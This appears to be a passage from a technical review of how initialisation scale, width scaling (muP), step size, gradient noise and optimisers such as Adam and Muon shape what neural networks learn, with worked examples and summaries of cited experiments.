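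The diagonal network's kernel is 4Σ(u_i² + v_i²)x_i x′_i, and both inputs start with the same coefficient, 8α². In the running example with α = 10, u_2 grows only from 10 to 10.05 and the coefficients barely change. With α = 0.01, u_2 grows from 0.01 to 1.58, and the coefficient for the second input ends up about 158 times the one for the first. Further training would then mostly change how the network uses the second input.

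Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any network can be made lazy by multiplying its output by a large constant, provided the output starts at or near zero. With a multiplier of 1,000, the underlying network needs to change its output by only 0.001 to change the final output by 1, so its weights hardly have to move. The researchers tried multipliers from 1 to 10 million on VGG-11, an image network, using CIFAR-10. They subtracted the network's initial output so that training started from zero, and rescaled the loss to match the multiplier. Test accuracy fell substantially as the multiplier grew, then levelled off.

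They then widened the networks to give lazy training a better chance. The lazy VGG-11 classified 61.7% of test images correctly, compared with 89.7% for the standard one. But the lazy network classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly, compared with 99.9% for the standard one. Much of the test gap may therefore come from a failure to fit the data in the time available, so the comparison does not isolate a difference between two exact fits.

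An experiment by Woodworth and colleagues on MNIST digits comes closer to doing so. They trained two-layer networks with 5,000 hidden neurons, multiplying the usual starting weights by a different constant for each. Every network classified all its training images correctly. Test error was about 1.4% for constants up to 2 and about 2.4% for constants of 50 or more. The usual starting weights were just small enough to avoid the lazy regime.

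Whether feature learning or lazy training generalises better can depend on the architecture and the data. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) used training sets of 10,000 examples and found that fully connected networks usually did better in the lazy regime, on CIFAR-10 and on several sets of small greyscale images, including MNIST. Convolutional networks did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10. Fully connected networks also did slightly better with feature learning when the researchers reduced each MNIST image to ten numbers that captured its main variation.

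The regime also affects which examples a network learns first. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) compared runs at equal training loss and found that ordinary nonlinear training had fitted easy examples better, and hard ones worse, than training a linearised version of the network. The nonlinear runs began to memorise wrongly labelled images later and reached higher test accuracy. (Large starting weights can also contribute to grokking, in which a network generalises only long after it has fitted its training data.)

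### Width

Making a network wider can push it into the lazy regime even if no one chooses a large multiplier. In one kind of two-layer network, the output is the sum of the contributions of n hidden neurons, multiplied by a constant. At the start, the contributions are random and mostly cancel. If each is of size 1 and n is 10,000, the sum is around 100 in size, so a constant of 1/√n, or 0.01, gives an output of size around 1.

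During training, the contributions can all change in the same direction, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. To raise the output by 1, each neuron has to add only 0.01. The wider the network, the less each neuron has to change, and in the limit of infinite width the features stay fixed. If the constant is 1/n instead, each neuron has to add 1 at any width, so the features still change during training.

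Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on a task whose labels came from a network with three hidden neurons. Test error was high for wide networks under 1/√n but stayed close to zero under 1/n. The common claim that very wide networks are lazy is therefore true only for certain scalings. They also showed theoretically that lazy training sets in when n times the constant grows without limit, as it does for 1/√n but not for 1/n.

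Depth has a similar choice of scaling. In a network with residual connections, an engineer can scale each layer's contribution in proportion to 1/depth or 1/√depth. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that even transformers reach qualitatively different solutions under the two scalings, and that nobody yet knows which limit is more important to study.

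### The maximal update parameterisation

In networks with more layers, each layer needs its own scaling. The maximal update parameterisation, or muP, sets the starting weights and step sizes so that every layer's features change by a similar amount at any width. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem muP solves using a network with one input, n hidden neurons and one output, f(x) = (V·U)x, where U and V are lists of n weights.

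Under the standard initialisation rules, each entry of U starts at about size 1 and each entry of V at about 1/√n, where n is the width. A training step of size 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ depends on the error. The new output contains the term θ(U·U)x. Since U·U is about n, a single step at a width of 10,000 changes the output by about 10,000θx.

Dividing the step size by n for both layers prevents the explosion, but each entry of U then moves by only about θ/1,000,000, so the input layer hardly learns. Under muP, the entries of V start at about 1/n, the step size for V is proportional to 1/n, and the step size for U is proportional to n. After one step, each entry of U has moved by about θ and the output has changed by a few times θx, regardless of the width.

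The exact rules depend on the optimiser. For Adam, a common one that adjusts the step for each weight separately, making a network ten times wider means dividing the step sizes of the hidden and output layers by ten and leaving the input layer's step size unchanged.

### Which training settings transfer to larger models

Under muP, the best step size for a small network is often close to the best for a large one, so engineers can tune the small one and copy its settings. When Yang and colleagues widened a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer, its best step size shifted by roughly a factor of ten under the standard rules but stayed stable under muP.

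They also tested the method on language models. With settings tuned on a model with 13 million weights, BERT-large, which has 350 million, reached a test loss of 1.683, against 1.731 for a well-tuned earlier version. Copying settings under the standard rules made training diverge. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, they tuned a model with 40 million, using 7% as much compute as the full training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. The two runs also differed in numerical precision and in how attention represented position, so the tuning may not account for all of the gain.

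Yang and colleagues did not expect weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) to transfer, because the right amount depends on the quantity of data as well as the size of the model. Weight decay also affects whether the step size transfers. When it is combined with Adam in the usual way, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the decay setting, so muP weakens the decay when it reduces η. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that in longer training runs of language models with up to a billion weights, the step size transferred well only when each step multiplied the weights by 1 − λ instead. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites evidence that, without such adjustments, muP helps mainly early in training.

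In practice, the best step size for a small model can also work for wider ones, but this has not been proved in general. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved for deep linear networks that the best step size converges to a non-zero constant as width grows. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points out that this proof keeps the input and output layers fixed, and that stable updates alone do not make the best step size independent of width. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found artificial cases in which the best settings converge with width but tuning a small model saves little computation. It conjectures that the large savings seen in practice depend on training having a simple, low-dimensional structure.

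### Whether behaviour transfers too

Two networks of different widths can train well with the same step size and still learn different functions. Yang and colleagues note that if the small network already computed the same function as the large one, there would be no reason to train the large one. The best settings must therefore stop changing at a width where the learned function is still changing, and they left open why this happens.

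*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) directly compared the functions learned by networks of different widths. On CIFAR-5m, a much larger set of images in the style of CIFAR-10, networks of realistic widths agreed on individual test images throughout training. On ImageNet and in language modelling, they agreed early on but diverged later in training. Part of the difference came from random starting weights, and averaging the outputs of several networks removes that part. The rest was systematic, since averages of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network.

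Models that agree closely on ordinary test data can still behave differently on unusual inputs, as did the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained at a single width. The transfer experiments on BERT and GPT-3 did not test whether a small model's responses to unusual inputs predict those of a large one.

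## What do step size, batch size and gradient noise do to the solution?

In the linear example with w1 + 2w2 = 5, every step size below 0.4 leads to the same solution, because the loss has the same curvature at every exact fit. In a network, the curvature differs from one exact fit to another, and gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is low enough for its step size, so a larger step size rules out some solutions.

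### The stability limit

For a single weight x with loss ½λx², where λ is the curvature, the gradient is λx. A step of size η therefore moves the weight from x to (1 − ηλ)x. The distance from the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so λ must be below 2/η.

With a step size of η = 0.01, the curvature limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step multiplies the error by −0.5, so it overshoots the minimum but lands half as far away on the other side. Ten steps cut the error to about a thousandth of its original size. At a curvature of 250, each step multiplies the error by −1.5, and ten steps multiply its size by about 58.

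With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. In the linear example the sharpness is 5 everywhere, which is why the step size has a limit of 0.4.

The diagonal network with w_i = u_i² − v_i² can fit the same equation, but its sharpness at an exact fit depends on the weights. It equals 4(u1² + v1²) + 16(u2² + v2²), which is at least 4|w1| + 16|w2|. The sharpness can be as low as 20 at the solution (5, 0), but is at least 40 at (0, 2.5), the solution approached as the starting weights shrink. With a step size of 0.06, gradient descent is stable only where the sharpness is below 33.3. It can therefore settle at (5, 0) but not at (0, 2.5), where any small error would grow. On the input (1, 0), the solution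 (5, 0) outputs 5 and the solution (0, 2.5) outputs 0.

### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that training usually doesn't stay below the limit, although standard optimisation theory assumes it does. They computed each gradient from the full training set, which removes minibatch noise, and tracked the sharpness. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

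With a very small step size, 2/600, the sharpness rose almost continuously but never reached its limit of 600. The researchers called this rise progressive sharpening. With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to its limit of 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the most curved direction. The oscillations grew, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. Training did not diverge, but entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of the run and the loss fluctuated over short periods but kept falling over long ones.

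In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300, so the larger step size had been limiting it.

Keeping sharpness below the limit throughout training is impractical for standard networks. When the researchers trained a VGG image network with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. An ordinary run would need a step size below 0.0009 to stay under the limit at that peak.

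Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changes the limit but not the pattern. In its classic form, which carries over a fraction β, the limit is (2 + 2β)/η, or 380 for β = 0.9 and η = 0.01.

The limit affects some runs more than others. Sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and it disappears in infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training because the loss flattens as the classifier's margins grow. Under SGD, the sharpness does not level off at a fixed value, though larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues did not know why progressive sharpening happens, and they did not claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation.

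### Why training does not diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained how training survives at the limit. Suppose the weights are swinging around a point w̄ along the most curved direction u, and are currently at w̄ + xu. If S is the sharpness, the gradient there is approximately

∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄).

The middle term produces the swing. It changes sign whenever x does, so it cancels over time. The last term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the swing. Since gradient descent moves against the gradient, this term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and the push gets stronger as the swings get larger.

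The result is a cycle with four stages, here with η = 0.01:

1. Progressive sharpening raises the sharpness past 200.
2. The swings grow. At a sharpness of 210, for example, each is 10% larger than the last.
3. Once the swings are large enough, the x² term lowers the sharpness faster than ordinary training raises it.
4. The sharpness falls below 200 and the swings shrink. At 190, each is 10% smaller than the last. The sharpness then starts to rise again.

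Apart from its oscillations, gradient descent behaves as if it were lowering the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Damian and colleagues proved that it stays close to this constrained path for a limited number of steps, assuming that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one curvature has reached the limit. Their equations closely matched the measured loss and sharpness of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer, all trained on squared error. When several curvatures are at the limit, which is common, the motion is more chaotic and the theorem does not apply.

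(*Product-Stability*, a 2026 paper, goes further for a restricted class of losses: *Product-Stability* (2026) proves that gradient descent can converge while the sharpness stays very close to 2/η.)

### Central flows

The detailed swings are hard to predict, but their average effect is much easier. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, derived a smooth path, the central flow, that follows the weights with the swings averaged out. When one curvature is at the limit, it obeys

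dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness.

We can derive σ² without fitting it to data. Let α = −∇L·∇S, which measures how fast ordinary training raises the sharpness, and let β now stand for the squared length of ∇S. Along the path, the sharpness changes at the rate η(α − ½σ²β). The sharpness has to stay at 2/η, so this rate must be zero, which gives σ² = 2α/β. When several curvatures are at the limit, σ² becomes a matrix that can be derived in the same way. When none are, the penalty vanishes and ordinary gradient flow remains.

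The researchers tested the method on three optimisers: gradient descent, RMSProp (which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients) and a version of RMSProp that uses one scale for all weights. They used six small architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and an LSTM. The image networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the sequence networks learned to sort short lists of numbers. Over long runs, the weights generally stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve, the size of the swings and the network's outputs.

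The match gets worse with very large steps and with ReLU units, and it is usually better for squared error than for cross-entropy. The derivation is not a proof, and it does not cover momentum or minibatches, so it does not yet describe how engineers train large models. The equation describes how the step size limits curvature but, as Cohen and colleagues point out, not how the limit affects what the network learns, and this gap matters for control.

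### Noise in the labels

Random noise can push training towards flatter regions even when the step size is far below the stability limit. The clearest results are for label noise, where the trainer adds a new random error to a label each time that label is used.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, showed that under squared error this noise has the effect of a penalty on

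R(w) = average over the training examples of ‖∇f(w; x)‖².

The penalty R measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. At an exact fit, it is proportional to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, or total curvature. The mechanism resembles self-stabilisation. Noise keeps displacing the weights, and the part of the gradient that depends on the square of the displacement does not average to zero. After training fits the data, this part makes the weights drift slowly among the exact fits towards lower R.

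In one experiment, two-layer ReLU networks were trained on 12 points in the plane. Networks with different starting weights fitted the points with visibly different, irregular curves when trained without noise, but all reached similar, simpler curves with noise. Another experiment used large starting weights to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. The test error stayed high without noise but fell to zero with it. Small starting weights produce the same preference for low rank, so noise could replace them in this case.

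The proof by Blanc and colleagues covered only a short stretch of the drift. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) analysed it over on the order of 1/η² steps, or about a million when the step size η is 0.001. They proved that for diagonal networks in which only a few inputs matter, label noise, whatever the initial scale of the weights, reduces the amount of data needed as much as starting with small weights does.

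However, the bias from noise can differ from the bias from small starting weights. In the running example R equals the sharpness, so its smallest value over the exact fits is 20, at (5, 0). With small enough steps, label noise eventually takes the diagonal network there, whether the starting weights are large or small. This solution is as sparse as (0, 2.5), the limit for small starting weights without noise, but it uses the smaller input instead of the larger one. Label noise favours the smaller input because the penalty on each coefficient is proportional to the square of its input.

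Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) showed in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that this penalty has strength ηs²/B, where η is the step size, s is the size of the label errors and B is the batch size. Doubling the step size or halving the batch size therefore doubles its strength. Large steps also penalise high curvature more heavily, because a curvature λ contributes −ln(1 − ηλ/2)/(2η), which is close to λ/4 only when ηλ is small. With η = 0.01, a curvature of 20 contributes 5.3, compared with 5 from λ/4. A curvature of 190 contributes 150 instead of 47.5, and the contribution goes to infinity as the curvature approaches the stability limit of 200.

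### Noise from minibatches

The only noise in ordinary SGD comes from the random choice of batches. Under squared error, this noise disappears at an exact fit, because each example's gradient is its error multiplied by the gradient of the output, so every batch gives a zero gradient. Damian and colleagues note that ordinary SGD therefore stays at a poor exact fit if it starts there, while SGD with added label noise can leave.

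Blanc and colleagues point out that adding label noise of +δ or −δ is equivalent to running ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every input twice, once with each altered label. No model can fit both labels, so the noise never disappears. They suggest, but do not prove, that real data that are hard to fit might have a similar effect.

Minibatch noise can also affect the path of training before the network fits the data. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that this noise is strongest along highly curved directions, which helps SGD leave sharp regions. It adds that SGD can instead be biased towards sharper regions when the label noise is uneven across directions. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) cites a 2026 result by Xu and colleagues that SGD has no bias towards flat minima. The bias towards flat minima is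 therefore well established for uniform label noise but not for SGD in general.

### The size of the gradient

Finite steps have a further effect, even without noise and below the stability limit. Gradient flow turns continuously as the slope changes, whereas a gradient descent step goes straight ahead. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated the difference and showed that gradient descent follows gradient flow more closely on the modified loss

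L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

The extra term penalises steep parts of the path. It is zero at every exact fit, so it cannot directly favour one over another, but it can change the path so that training reaches a different fit. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger steps led to flatter solutions and better test accuracy. Adding the same penalty explicitly also improved accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues compared this correction with central flows. Below the stability limit, the correction improved on gradient flow only slightly, because gradient flow was already accurate there. It failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises. They also found that adding the penalty explicitly lowers the stability limit, which confounds experiments that use this method. With η = 0.01 and a penalty of (0.01/4)‖∇L‖², for example, the limit falls from 200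 to about 124. Any gain in accuracy may therefore come from the tighter limit on sharpness.

### Large batches and sharp solutions

Flatness became a popular explanation for generalisation partly because of experiments by Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches containing 10% of the training set, each time until the loss stopped improving. They then searched a tiny box around each solution for the highest training loss. The sharpness scores below are the rise from the original loss to that maximum, as a percentage of one plus the original loss, not Hessian eigenvalues.

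| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness score, small batch | Sharpness score, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
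| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

In all six cases the large batch gave a sharper solution and lower test accuracy. But the size of the rise in sharpness does not predict the size of the drop in accuracy. On MNIST the sharpness score rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while for the deep network on CIFAR-100 the score rose 33-fold and accuracy fell by 5.3 points. Batch size also affects more than sharpness, so the experiment can't show that sharpness caused the loss of accuracy.

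Later work showed that large batches need not reduce accuracy. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes experiments in which researchers attributed the accuracy gap to the smaller number of weight updates and closed it by adjusting the number of updates. Another team trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images and lost no accuracy. They increased the step size in proportion to the batch size and raised it gradually at the start of training.

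*Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on full batches with randomised data augmentation reached 95.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, matching a highly tuned SGD run. Augmentation adds randomness, but full-batch training also matched tuned SGD without it, so minibatch noise is not essential for good generalisation on this benchmark. Flatness may still play a role, since full-batch training also limits sharpness. Damian and colleagues found in one standard setting that full-batch gradient descent generalised better with larger steps.

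### The same function can be flat or sharp

A more basic objection is that sharpness depends on how the weights express a function. For example, suppose the model f(x) = abx, with weights a and b, is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1. It fits exactly whenever ab = 1, and its sharpness there is a² + b². The weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both compute f(x) = x, so they generalise identically, but the sharpness is 2 for the first pair and about 10,000 for the second.

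Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that ReLU networks have the same property. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the function unchanged but can make the sharpness arbitrarily large. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't help, because in these networks that volume is infinite at every minimum where no layer's weights are all zero.

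This rules out any general law that sharp solutions must generalise badly. It also means that an optimiser can move to a flatter region without changing what the network computes. Sharpness may still help predict generalisation among the solutions that training reaches, which are not arbitrary rescalings of one another.

### Does flatness predict generalisation?

Researchers responded with measures of sharpness that rescaling does not affect. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested these measures on a wide range of models and found them to be poor indicators of generalisation. The correlation was clearly positive in some narrow settings, such as ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a particular combination of data augmentations, but not across all the models together. Sharpness tended to reflect the step size instead, and in several cases the sharper solutions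 did better out of distribution.

Flatness can also fail to help when an algorithm seeks it directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), lowers the highest loss near the current weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. It often improves test accuracy, but flatness may not be the only reason. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found three situations among two-layer ReLU networks, depending on the data and architecture. In the first, flatness provably guarantees generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest models generalise badly, and sharpness-minimising algorithms also fail to generalise. In the third, such models exist but the algorithms still generalise well, so something other than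 flatness must account for their success.

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proved that in convex problems, where the theory is simpler, a sharpness-aware version of gradient descent can reach a flat minimum but generalise worse than ordinary gradient descent. It also showed that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can end at a minimum that is not flat.

Recent experiments have further weakened the case for flatness. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay, data augmentation and SAM often led to sharper solutions, which could generalise better and be more robust. They also showed that a tighter decision boundary can make a model sharper even when it generalises perfectly, so sharpness does not necessarily indicate memorisation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compared solutions found with different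 amounts of data. Solutions found with a large dataset were sharp when measured on a smaller dataset's loss, but they generalised better than the flat solutions found by training on the smaller dataset. In such a case, a stronger preference for flatness on the small dataset would push training away from the better solution.

Flatness and generalisation are still somewhat correlated. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) compared SGD and Adam with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Flatter solutions tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance, to a similar extent for all three optimisers. The relation was less reliable between optimisers. Muon's solutions were flatter by a measure that adjusts for the scale of the weights, but their generalisation gap was not correspondingly smaller.

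## Does the choice of optimiser change what is learned?

Step size and batch size change how far and how noisily the weights move, but plain gradient descent and SGD always step along a gradient. Engineers train most large models with optimisers that also change the direction of each step. In the running example, w1 + 2w2 = 5, changing the direction can lead to a different solution.

### Adam and Muon

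For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of its recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Each step changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient for a weight stays near some value g, then m is about g and √v is about |g|, so the weight moves by about η however large or small g is. Without the averaging and the constant, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by exactly η in the direction that lowers the loss.

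In the running example, gradient descent from (0, 0) moves w2 twice as far as w1 and ends at (1, 2). Sign descent moves both weights equally and reaches the line at (5/3, 5/3), though its steps have to shrink near the end or the weights will keep crossing the line. Adam also moves both weights equally, even with its averaging, because the gradient for w2 is always twice the gradient for w1 and the factor of two cancels in m/√v.

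Among all exact fits, (5/3, 5/3) has the smallest maximum weight and (1, 2) has the smallest Euclidean norm. On the new input (1, 0), (5/3, 5/3) gives 1.67 and (1, 2) gives 1.

Muon updates a whole matrix of weights at once. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M, writes M as UΣVᵀ by singular value decomposition, and replaces every non-zero singular value in Σ with 1. The step is then −ηUVᵀ. The exact decomposition is too slow to compute at every step, so Muon uses a fast approximation. Theorists usually study spectral descent, which is Muon with the exact decomposition and no averaging.

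Suppose the gradient matrix has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Its singular values are 4 and 1, so gradient descent moves four times as far along the stronger component as along the weaker one. Spectral descent replaces the matrix with one whose rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it moves equally far along both. Sign descent replaces every entry with 1, which gives a matrix with singular values 2 and 0, so it does not move along the weaker component.

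When the weights form a single row, as in the running example, the gradient has only one singular value. Spectral descent then changes the length of each step but not its direction, and it ends at (1, 2).

### Margins and limits on the weights

The margin theorem for gradient descent measures the size of the weights by their Euclidean length. Similar theorems hold for Adam, with size measured by the largest single weight, and for Muon, with size measured by the largest spectral norm of any layer. A matrix's spectral norm is its largest singular value.

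Earlier researchers proved these results for linear models. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi extended them to smooth homogeneous networks, where the weights approach the direction of a KKT point of the matching margin problem. They assume infinitely small steps, a suitably decaying step size, and weights whose direction converges with a positive margin. The theorems do not cover ordinary ReLU networks, which are not smooth.

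Small details of the optimiser can change the result. An earlier analysis kept the constant ε in Adam's denominator and found that Adam favours the ordinary Euclidean margin, because the gradients eventually become so small that ε dominates. In practice ε is negligible throughout training, so Gronich and Vardi leave it out. They also cite a proof that Adam's bias can change when it processes the data in batches, even for a linear model.

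AdamW, a common choice for language models, is Adam with weight decay. Each step shrinks a weight w by ηλw, and the gradient update moves it by at most about η. At size 1/λ the shrinkage is η, which cancels the largest gradient update, so weights cannot settle beyond 1/λ. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theorem behind this argument: if AdamW converges, its end point meets the first-order conditions for minimising the loss with every weight at most 1/λ in size. Muon with weight decay has the same limit on the spectral norm. These limits can leave many solutions open. With λ = 0.1, no weight can exceed 10 in size, which allows all of (1, 2), (5, 0) and (5/3, 5/3).

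The same researchers constructed a ReLU network with two hidden neurons in which the limits force AdamW and Muon into separate regions of weights that fit the data exactly. Any continuous path between the regions passes through weights with a loss of at least ½. They also trained small GPT-2 language models with each optimiser and measured the stable rank of the weights, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. The stable rank was about 61 under AdamW and 140 under Muon, although the losses were close, at 3.51 and 3.48.

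A privacy attack provides some evidence that these biases matter in real training runs. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026) reconstructs training images from a classifier's final weights, using the KKT condition that expresses the weights in terms of the training examples. Reconstructions are scored for similarity to the originals, and an image becomes recognisable at about 0.4. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, reconstructions scored 0.551 under Muon and 0.229 under SGD. Without extra assumptions about what images look like, reconstructions from classifiers trained with Adam scored at most 0.249 on every task. The proposed reason is that Adam's KKT condition contains too little information about the sizes of the weights to identify individual images.

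### Learning components in sequence or together

Margin theorems describe the model at the end of a very long training run, and they don't guarantee good predictions on new data. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies how the model changes during training.

In a deep linear network with small starting weights, gradient descent learns the strongest component of the task first. Under spectral descent, every component grows at the same speed until it is fully learned. In a two-layer network that starts near zero, spectral descent brings each component to strength t² at time t, until it reaches its full strength in the data. If two components have full strengths of 4 and 1, both reach strength 1 at time 1. The weaker one is then fully learned, while the stronger one is a quarter learned and takes until time 2 to finish.

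This also helps explain why Muon is fast. Gradient descent slows down near a saddle point before it learns each new component, because the gradient there almost vanishes even though the loss can still fall. Spectral descent takes full-sized steps even when the gradient is tiny, so it doesn't slow down there.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that this speed comes with a drawback. Learning components one at a time is a form of simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions first or to prefer them. Muon lacks this form of the bias, and the researchers looked for tasks where its absence would matter.

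### A digit and a pixel

They added one bright pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that depended on the digit. A network could then classify the training images by the digit's shape, the pixel or both. To find out which it used, they tested it on images with no added pixel and on images with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

A small convolutional network trained with SGD relied on shape alone for much longer than one trained with Muon. At the end of training, when shape and pixel disagreed, the SGD network followed the shape more often and the Muon network the pixel. The SGD network's preference remained stable when training ran for 100 epochs instead of 10. A linear classifier fitted to the last hidden layer recovered both features perfectly from either network, so both networks represented both features, and the optimiser changed only how much each one affected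 the network's predictions.

SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on digits alone when the pixel was faint, but Muon did when it was bright. This fits the explanation from linear networks that SGD concentrates on whichever feature is stronger, since increasing the brightness makes the pixel the stronger one. The pattern also held when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel. However, the comparison uses each network's peak accuracy during training, and to stop at that point an engineer would need test images without the spurious feature, and so would already have to know about it.

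### Shared structure

Many solutions fit the training data in their routing task exactly, so networks trained with different optimisers can still differ after training. The network has seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, but a given number must always produce the same output vector, whichever source and destination are in use. Each source and destination has its own linear layer, but all of them share a 64-by-64 hidden layer. Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairs of source and destination.

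SGD and spectral descent both fitted the 14 training pairs. The SGD network was also correct on the other 35, and its hidden layer had an effective rank (a measure of how many directions a matrix substantially uses) of about 4, which matches the four numbers. The network trained by spectral descent memorised the training pairs and did poorly on the rest, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank.

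The difference comes from how quickly shared features grow. Under gradient descent, a feature shared by many pairs receives gradient from all of them, so it grows much faster than a feature specific to one pair. Spectral descent removes this advantage by making all components of a step the same size.

Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar contrast in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from other positions in the input. They proved that in a simplified linear model, gradient descent learns one head at a time, while spectral descent learns all heads together. When they simulated a model with 20 heads on a task that needed two, gradient descent used two and spectral descent used all 20.

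They then trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences that go round a circle of eight numbers in equal steps. The training sequences had steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With SGD, the network predicted sequences with the unseen step of −2 almost as well as those with a step of 2, but it predicted the −2 sequences poorly with Muon, Adam or AdamW.

This result is fragile. SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation, added the fully connected layers that normally follow attention, or made the heads smaller. Standard language models use cross-entropy, normalisation and fully connected layers, so the experiment provides little evidence about them. Presenting the steps to Muon in a planned order didn't help. Switching on the weights gradually, one head at a time, let AdamW learn the unseen step, but its success varied greatly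 with the step size.

The loss of simplicity bias may also depend on batch size. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that noise from small batches restores the bias in Muon. In the routing task, though, spectral descent memorised the pairs even with batches of 14 examples.

### Rare classes and dominant spurious features

Vasudeva and colleagues found that Muon did better than SGD on data in which the features that matter are weak. One of their linear examples has three classes that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, and the rarer a class, the weaker its component. When each method has learned 77% of the most common class's component, spectral descent has learned all of the rarest class's component, while gradient descent has learned only 53% of it. Both methods eventually reach the same solution, so spectral descent's advantage in this example lasts only until training converges.

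They found the same pattern in neural networks. In one experiment, 99% of the training images showed a digit in its usual colour, and colour dominated the strongest components of the data. Accuracy on digits in an unusual colour rose earlier with Muon than with two optimisers that normalise their steps in other ways. On versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which common classes had 20 times as many images as rare ones, Muon did better on the rare classes, especially early in training.

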